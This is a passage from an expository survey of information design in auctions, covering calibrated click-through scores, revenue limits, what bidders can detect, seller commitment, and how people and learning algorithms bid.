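Bergemann and colleagues prove that no calibrated structure earns more in this example. Their theorem covers two advertisers and two possible combinations of rates. It requires that the same advertiser always has the higher rate, that the two rates move in the same direction, and that the weaker advertiser's best rate is no higher than the stronger one's average. The seller then earns the most by hiding all the variation in the stronger advertiser's rate and revealing all of it in the weaker one's. The allocation is efficient, so the entire revenue shortfall of 0.589, about two thirds of the welfare, goes to the stronger advertiser.

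The seller can therefore earn more when the stronger advertiser gets worse. If her lower rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, welfare drops from 0.9 to 0.7, but the maximum revenue rises from 0.311 to 0.343 because the advertiser's average score moves closer to her rival's.

If the two rates move in opposite directions, the same policy backfires. With rates of (1, 0.2) or (0.8, 0.4) the covariance is negative, and fixing only the stronger advertiser's score earns 0.289, less than the 0.300 from disclosing everything or nothing. Bergemann and colleagues show that the seller should then disclose part of the information about each advertiser. One way to do it in eight typical auctions is:

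| True rates | Scores | Auctions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.25) | 3 |
| (1, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.35) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.25) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.35) | 3 |

In the two middle rows, the stronger advertiser has the same score, and her rival's score is now higher when her own rate is higher. The seller has created a small set of auctions in which the scores vary as the earlier policy requires, and uses that policy there. But this raises revenue only to 0.3014.

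The seller can gain more when either advertiser might have the higher rate. Suppose the rates are (1, 0.2) or (0.4, 0.6), equally likely, so the averages are 0.7 and 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.8. Full disclosure earns 0.3, and disclosing nothing earns 0.4. Bergemann and colleagues show that the seller can always improve on both by separating out a small group of auctions in which the average rates are equal and using near-equal scores there. The largest such group in this example contains all the auctions with rates (0.4, 0.6) and a quarter of those with (1, 0.2). Both advertisers then average 0.52, and the seller collects about 0.425, almost the full welfare of these auctions. In the rest, the seller reveals the true rates and earns another 0.075, which brings the total close to 0.5.

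These cases together give the general result for two advertisers and two combinations of rates: some intermediate policy earns strictly more than both full disclosure and silence. (There are trivial exceptions. If the two rates are always equal, full disclosure already earns everything.)

### The auctions a bidder wins are not a fair sample

An advertiser who wanted to check her scores could compare them with her clicks only in the auctions she won.

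In the example with scores near 3/4, she wins half of her auctions. Her ad would attract clicks at an average rate of 7/8 in those she wins and 5/8 in those she loses, which makes 3/4 overall. So her records show 87.5 clicks per hundred views, while her scores predicted about 75. The breakdown by score looks even stranger:

| Her score | Share of her wins | Click rate when she wins |
|---|---|---|
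| Just below 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Just above 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/6 |

When a bidder wins, a lower score goes with a higher expected click rate. With a low score she can win only a tie, and in nearly all such ties both rates are 1. With a high score she also wins some ties in which both rates are 1/2.

If she could see her scores, she would soon notice that her ads were getting more clicks than predicted. With rates this high, a gap between 7/8 and 3/4 is three standard errors after roughly 110 views. Real click-through rates are far lower, so the test takes longer. If the rates were 0.5 or 1 percent instead, she would need about 43,000 views to be equally sure. She might not object, since extra clicks look like good news, but they mean that her price per click is too high for the ads she wins, because the auction divides by her score to set that price.

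The seller would lose the advantage over disclosing nothing if each score also had to be correct among the auctions the advertiser wins, separately at each price per click. The winner's rate would then equal her score on average at every price, and the second part of the revenue formula would be zero. With two advertisers, the half-sum limit would apply again, and the most the seller could earn in this example would fall from 7/8 to 3/4, the same as from disclosing nothing.

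### What an advertiser could not detect

Even that standard would be hard to enforce, because it still depends on the scores of ads that lose. In the example with rates of (1, 0.4) or (0.8, 0.2), the weaker advertiser never wins, so her ad gets no clicks that could confirm or contradict her score. If the seller secretly raised that score to 0.89 and left the stronger advertiser's at 0.9, revenue would rise from 0.311 to 0.89. The stronger advertiser could confirm from her records that her own score was correct. She would notice only that her price per click had risen almost to her full value, which a strong rival would also cause.

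To catch this, an auditor would have to show losing ads to some visitors at random. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* studies how to measure calibration error from random samples of predictions and outcomes, but an advertiser's wins are not a random sample.

*Naive Calibration* (2026) studies people who learn from this kind of selected record. An agent interprets a signal by fitting a simple prediction rule to past signals and outcomes, and her decision affects whether the current case is added to her data. Her behaviour settles into a pattern that looks pessimistic, and this feedback makes it worse. One application is to second-price auctions.

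In the auction where visitors click on everything or nothing, advertisers can learn from their wins what a signal is worth. An advertiser who keeps records finds that the signal 1/3 has never brought her a click, and stops bidding on it. Once all three advertisers do so, the price for visitors who click on nothing falls to zero, and revenue drops from 2/3 to 1/2, which is the full expected welfare. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2025) builds such learning into the theory. The designer uses one fixed mechanism repeatedly, participants learn from what they receive, and the mechanism must still give them the right incentives once they have learned everything its repeated use reveals. The signals in this example fail that test. Near-equal scores in a click-through auction with one space pass it, because an advertiser's best bid stays the same whatever she learns about her click-through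 rate.

In practice, calibration is always approximate. *Truthful by Omission* (2026), which studies auctions for ads inside language models' answers, shows that small errors do limited harm. If bidders' values are at most V, at most K possible clicks matter, and each click probability is wrong by at most ε, no bidder can gain more than 2VKε on average by misreporting her value. For V = 1, K = 3 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.06. Even with these errors, an honest bidder never pays more than her value.

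Those guarantees concern the bidders' incentives. A seller who may choose the direction of the errors can still profit from the errors. With the rates of (1, 0.4) or (0.8, 0.2), if every score may be off by up to 0.01, the seller can raise revenue from 0.311 to 0.325 by lowering the stronger advertiser's score to 0.89 and raising her rival's to 0.41 or 0.21. With a tolerance of 0.05, revenue reaches 0.382. Between symmetric advertisers, the same tolerance adds almost nothing, because the seller already collects nearly the whole welfare with exactly calibrated scores.

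## What bidders must know, accept and expect of each other

The upper bound on revenue assumes only that a bidder won't join an auction if, before learning anything, she expects to lose money. The schemes that approach this bound differ in how much she can learn and still be willing to take part.

### How late a bidder could still withdraw

An entry fee works only if bidders pay it before they learn their values. Other schemes would survive a later right to withdraw, and a few would survive even if the winner could cancel after seeing what she had bought:

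| Scheme | Latest point at which every bidder would still agree to take part | Largest loss after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee, then full disclosure (uniform values) | Before learning her value | 1/6 |
| Side bets (values of 1 or 2, matching with probability 3/4) | After learning her value | 3/8 |
| Coded inspection (independent values of 1 or 2) | After receiving her message | 1/2 |
| Statistically independent signals (uniform values) | After learning every bidder's signal | 1/2 |
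| Rare alternative profiles, second-price auction | After the outcome | 0 |
| Private suggested bids, first-price auction | After the outcome | 0 |
| Near-equal scores, click-through auction | After the outcome | 0 |

The loss from side bets has no upper limit, because the bets grow as the correlation weakens. With independent signals the loss is limited, but the winner loses money half the time. She may pay just over 1/2 for an item that turns out to be worth almost nothing to her.

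The scheme with rare alternatives protects the winner better against overpaying. In the example with 2,000 auctions, neither bidder ever pays more than the item is worth to her, but this depends on how her rival bids. If bidder 1 bid too little in the common profile, bidder 2 would win a worthless item and have to pay for it.

An advertiser in a click-through auction who bids her value per click never pays more than that value for a click, regardless of what her rivals bid or what scores the seller assigns.

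Even so, the value of a click is usually an average. Suppose a click is worth 1 to an advertiser because one visitor in fifty buys something that earns her 50. At a price of 0.99 per click, she loses money on 49 clicks out of 50. Chen and colleagues list three common ways of selling ads: per view, per click and per conversion (a purchase or another result the advertiser wants). Each successive method shifts more risk from the advertiser to the platform.

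### Equilibria in which nobody competes

In any second-price auction, if one bidder bids an enormous sum and all the others bid zero, she wins and pays nothing. Nobody gains by outbidding her, because they would have to pay her bid. This is a Bayes Nash equilibrium under every information structure, so signals alone cannot guarantee the seller any revenue. The same equilibrium exists in a click-through auction. A theorem about revenue therefore needs an explicit assumption about which equilibria are excluded.

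Badanidiyuru and colleagues assume that a bidder who has a dominant strategy uses it. In a click-through auction with one space, every advertiser has a dominant strategy, so the assumption determines every bid. In a second-price auction with private signals, it determines only the bids of the informed bidders, who could learn nothing about their own values from the uninformed one. The scheme with rare alternatives works because these bids leave the uninformed bidder only one sensible range to bid in. Under the conditions on values given earlier, its revenue guarantee therefore holds even in the worst equilibrium the assumption allows.

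Liu and colleagues use a different restriction, which they take from the work on first-price auctions. A bidder never bids more than the highest value she still thinks possible. How much this excludes depends on what the seller has told her. Take two bidders with independent uniform values:

- Under full disclosure, the restriction rules out the zero-revenue equilibrium. If bidder 2 always bid 0, bidder 1 could still bid no more than her own value, so bidder 2 could outbid her at a profit whenever bidder 2 valued the item more.
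- With the independent signals that extract everything, each bidder thinks her value might be as high as 1. Bidder 1 may therefore always bid 1. Bidder 2's best response is to bid 0, and the seller earns nothing.

The restriction is therefore ineffective when the seller hides the values, as the scheme requires. So Liu and colleagues' two theorems prove that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the bidders will play it.

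The problem doesn't arise in a first-price auction. A winner pays her own bid, so she has no reason to bid an enormous sum, and if everybody bid zero, anyone could win by bidding slightly more. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris extend this argument to derive a lower bound on revenue. In the earlier case of two bidders who share a value uniform on [0, 1], suppose the winning bid is always the same fraction c of the value and each bidder wins half the time.

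- The bidders' combined surplus is (1 − c)/2 on average, so each earns (1 − c)/4.
- Either could instead always bid slightly more than c, which is the highest bid that ever wins. She would then win every auction and earn 1/2 − c.
- She has no reason to switch only if 1/2 − c ≤ (1 − c)/4, which means that c is at least 1/3.

Revenue is c/2, so it is at least 1/6. The general proof covers every other pattern of bids and gives the same lower bound. With two independent uniform values, the lower bound is 0.096, as given earlier.

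In later work, they find that the first-price auction's guarantee is at least as high as that of any auction that earns the same revenue when values are symmetric, independent and privately known. These include the second-price and all-pay auctions. But the first-price, second-price and ascending auctions have the same guarantee if one considers only symmetric settings in which high signals tend to occur together, and only equilibria in which a higher signal leads to a higher bid.

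### Bidders who know their own values

Nearly all schemes for extracting the surplus by designing signals assume that bidders at first know nothing about their own values. If bidders already know their values, bidding them is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, so nothing the seller tells them can change the price. With two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], expected revenue is then 1/3.

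In a first-price auction the seller's messages still matter, because a bidder wants to know how little she can bid and still win. But Bergemann, Brooks and Morris show that revenue stays below 2/3, because each bidder can secure a profit for herself. In this example, if nobody bids more than her value, a bidder with value v who always bids v/2 beats every rival whose value is below v/2. She therefore wins with probability at least v/2 and gains v/2 when she does, so she earns at least v²/4 whatever the seller has told her rival. The average of v²/4 is 1/12, so the two bidders together keep at least 1/6 and the seller gets at most 1/2.

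The seller can earn that much. According to Bergemann and colleagues, revenue is highest when the bidders know who has the highest value, but that bidder has only partial information about the others' values. Suppose the stronger bidder's value is 1, and the seller tells her that her rival's value is either 1/2 or 3/4, with equal probability. The rival knows she will lose and bids her own value. If the stronger bidder bids just over 1/2, she wins half the time and gains 1/2 when she does. If she bids just over 3/4, she always wins and gains 1/4. Both bids earn her 1/4 on average, so she is willing to make the higher one, and the seller collects 3/4 even when the rival's value is only 1/2.

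Bergemann, Brooks and Morris adapt this method from their work on price discrimination, where a monopolist is the one who must be made indifferent between two prices. Messages of this kind, one set for each value of the stronger bidder, hold both bidders to the minimum they can secure:

| Two uniform bidders | Bidders know nothing at first | Bidders know their own values |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, best signals | 2/3 | 1/3 |
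| First-price auction, best signals | 2/3, or arbitrarily close | 1/2 |

### Advertisers whose value per click is private

Bergemann and colleagues assume that the seller knows what a click is worth to each advertiser, and they leave the case of private values open. Chen and colleagues study that case with a model in which each advertiser knows her own value per click, and the seller knows only the distributions from which the values are independently drawn. Advertisers still bid their true values whatever their scores. The difficulty is in setting the scores, because the construction with nearly equal scores requires the seller to know in advance who will win.

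Suppose one of two advertisers has a click-through rate of 1 and the other has a rate of 1/2. Each is equally likely to have the higher rate. The seller believes that both value a click at 1, but advertiser 1 values it at 0.9. The seller could earn at most 0.95.

| Gap between neighbouring scores | Who wins | Revenue the seller expected | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Advertiser 2, always | 0.99 | 0.67 |
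| 19 percent (the five scores from 0.5 to 1) | The advertiser with the higher rate | 0.84 | 0.80 |

With a gap of 1 percent, advertiser 1's lower bid outweighs any advantage in her score. Advertiser 2 then wins even when her rate is only 1/2, and the seller earns about as much as by disclosing nothing. A gap of 19 percent makes up for the difference in bids but lowers the price. A seller who doesn't know the values per click therefore has to find the best compromise between a gap that is too small and one that is too large.

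Chen and colleagues express this compromise as a single number, the ratio x of the lower score to the higher one. Let the rates be 1 and l, and let both values per click be uniform on [0, 1]. The advertiser with rate 1 gets the higher score. She wins when her value exceeds x times her rival's, and these wins contribute x/2 − x²/3 to revenue. The other advertiser's wins contribute l·x/6. The total is

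R(x) = (3 + l)·x/6 − x²/3,

which is highest at x = (3 + l)/4. For l = 0.6, the best ratio is 0.9:

| Scores | Ratio x | Revenue | Lost welfare | Bidder surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Best ratio | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.015 | 0.275 |
| Equal scores (no disclosure) | 1 | 0.267 | 0.027 | 0.267 |
| Ceiling | | 0.560 | 0 | 0 |

The seller can't send 0.9 and 1 every time, because the scores must be calibrated. As in the case of known values, Chen and colleagues spread the scores over a geometric sequence, each 0.9 times the next. In this example the scores run from about 0.656 to 1, and the two advertisers tie at the lowest score about 3 percent of the time. Revenue is 0.2698, so calibration reduces it very little.

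But with uniform values, R(x) at its best is only between 37.5 and 50 percent of maximum welfare, depending on l, and it exceeds the revenue from disclosing nothing by at most one eighth. If values follow an exponential distribution, the best ratio is 1, and the seller should disclose nothing. Correlated scores were therefore powerful in this auction largely because the seller was assumed to know the bids in advance.

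For two bidders whose rates are symmetric, Chen and colleagues prove that a seller can do well without knowing the distribution of values. The seller uses the ratio (3 + l)/4, as if values were uniform. This earns at least

0.995 · (f_min/f_max)²

of the best possible revenue, where f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest densities of the value distribution on its range. The values must be independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and its hazard rate must be monotone, meaning that among values of at least v, the share lying just above v rises with v. For uniform values the guarantee is 99.5 percent. If the highest density is 1.5 times the lowest, it drops to 44 percent. The comparison is with the best scores in the same auction, so even 99.5 percent can leave more than half of the welfare with the bidders.

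The other main result covers asymmetric rates and more than two bidders. For any small ε, an algorithm finds calibrated scores that yield at least 1 − O(ε) of the best revenue possible with calibrated scores. Rounding all scores to a grid makes the problem smaller but breaks the calibration. The algorithm therefore sets aside a little probability before rounding the rest, then uses that reserve to correct each score's average.

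This is possible because the values are private. When the seller knows the values, a tiny change in a score can switch the winner and make revenue jump, but when they are random, the same change only slightly alters the odds of who wins. The proof therefore requires that no single value has positive probability. The running time grows exponentially with the number of bidders, so the theorem is useful only when there are few. The same method works with a fixed reserve price.

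### Agreeing about the odds

All these models assume a common prior, but some schemes depend on it much more than others. An advertiser in a click-through auction can bid correctly without knowing anything about click-through rates. Only the seller needs the distribution, to calibrate the scores. In Badanidiyuru and colleagues' three-bidder example, bidder 1 needs to know what the two profiles are, but she can be badly wrong about how often the rare one occurs.

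The independent signals for two uniform bidders are more delicate. At full extraction, the item is worth exactly the price to the winner on average. A bidder who underestimates it by even 1 percent expects a loss at every price and would rather not win. The seller can allow for some underestimation by using the strict equilibria of the same signals. Suppose both bidders bid 90 percent of their signals. A bidder who underestimates the item by less than 10 percent still expects to gain from winning when her signal is the higher one and to lose from winning otherwise, so her best bid doesn't change. Revenue falls from 0.667 to 0.6. Each percentage point of tolerance costs the seller 1 percent of revenue.

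### Trusting the seller

A seller who has persuaded both bidders to bid their signals would be tempted to send each of them a signal of 1, which would raise the price from an average of 2/3 to 1 until they noticed. Chen and colleagues give practical reasons for assuming that the seller will keep to its announced policy. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon have reputations as authorities to protect, and they build their auction rules and disclosure policies into software and explain them in user manuals.

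Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested what happens without commitment. In their laboratory auctions, a participant played the seller, kept the revenue and, in some treatments, could decide the outcome. Sellers who could break the second-price rules often did so and overcharged. Bidders allowed for this, and a large majority of their bids lay between the theoretical predictions for a first-price auction and for a second-price auction with a seller who must follow the rules.

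A small model shows why bids should fall in that range. Suppose two bidders each know their own value, drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], and expect the seller to charge the winner her own bid with probability q and the second-highest bid otherwise. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids v/(1 + q), which falls from v with an honest seller to v/2 with one who always cheats. Average revenue is 1/3 for every q, so the seller gains nothing from cheating that bidders expect.

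In this model, bidders need to predict only how often the seller will overcharge. A seller who designs the signals can cheat in more ways, because bidders must also trust the rule that links signals to values.

### People and software that learn to bid

Chen and colleagues call truthful bidding an assumption about behaviour, and they cite experimental evidence that people do not usually bid truthfully, even when advised to. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, ran a controlled ad auction to test whether people at least minimise regret, the amount by which the best fixed bid would have beaten the bids they made. Players with high values did, but those with low values significantly overbid.

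In a second-price auction, the highest losing bid sets the price, so if weak bidders bid too much, the seller earns more than theory predicts for a while. But in a scheme that leaves the winner almost no margin, a slightly higher price makes her lose money on her purchases, which gives her a reason to lower her own bids.

Professional bidders also adjust imperfectly. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, studied an online ad platform that switched from second-price to first-price rules. They compared bids by the same bidder for the same ad in the same place on the same page. Bids fell after the switch, but by less than they should have, given the competition each bidder faced. With two bidders with uniformly distributed values, bids should fall by half. If they fell by only 30 percent, the seller would earn 0.47 instead of 0.33.

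Advertisers often have too little information to work out an equilibrium. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* points out that platforms often don't fully specify their pricing rules. For example, a platform may disclose that it uses reserve prices, but not what they are or how it calculates them. The paper therefore simulates bidders with two learning algorithms, Hedge and EXP3-IX, which need only feedback about a bidder's own rewards and are not designed for any particular auction format.

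Learners of this kind would struggle with the three-bidder example, where bidder 1 gains only 0.0001 per auction from the right bid but loses about 0.97 if she bids above 1. An algorithm that tried such a bid once in 10,000 auctions would lose roughly as much from it as it could gain over all 10,000. If it stayed with low bids, its regret would be 0.0001 per auction, which most analysts would count as successful learning. The seller would then earn about 0.01 instead of 0.99. The algorithm would also never win, so it would never learn that the item is sometimes worth 1.

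Learning is safer for the bidder in a click-through auction. Her value per click is the best fixed bid against any history of rival bids, so an algorithm that minimises regret has a stable target. With scores 1 percent apart, mistakes are also cheap. Take the case in which one advertiser always has a rate of 1 and the other a rate of 1/2:

| Advertiser 1's mistake | Average cost to her per auction | Seller's revenue |
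|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.99 |
| Always bids 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Always bids 1.1 | 0.0025 | 0.75 |

A seller who takes nearly all the surplus leaves bidders with little reason to correct their mistakes, even when the right bid is a dominant strategy. The seller bears almost the whole cost of those mistakes.

Many advertisers now bid through software that has to keep within a budget. Chen and colleagues analyze only manual bidding and leave the effect of information design on automated bidders to future research. They cite a 2019 study of adaptive pacing by Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur. A pacing program typically bids a fraction of the advertiser's value and adjusts that fraction so that the budget lasts. Even if two advertisers give their software their true values, one program may bid 90 percent of its advertiser's value while the other bids the full value. The near-equal scores then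 fail in the same way as when the first advertiser's true value is 0.9, and the seller's revenue falls from 0.99 to 0.67.
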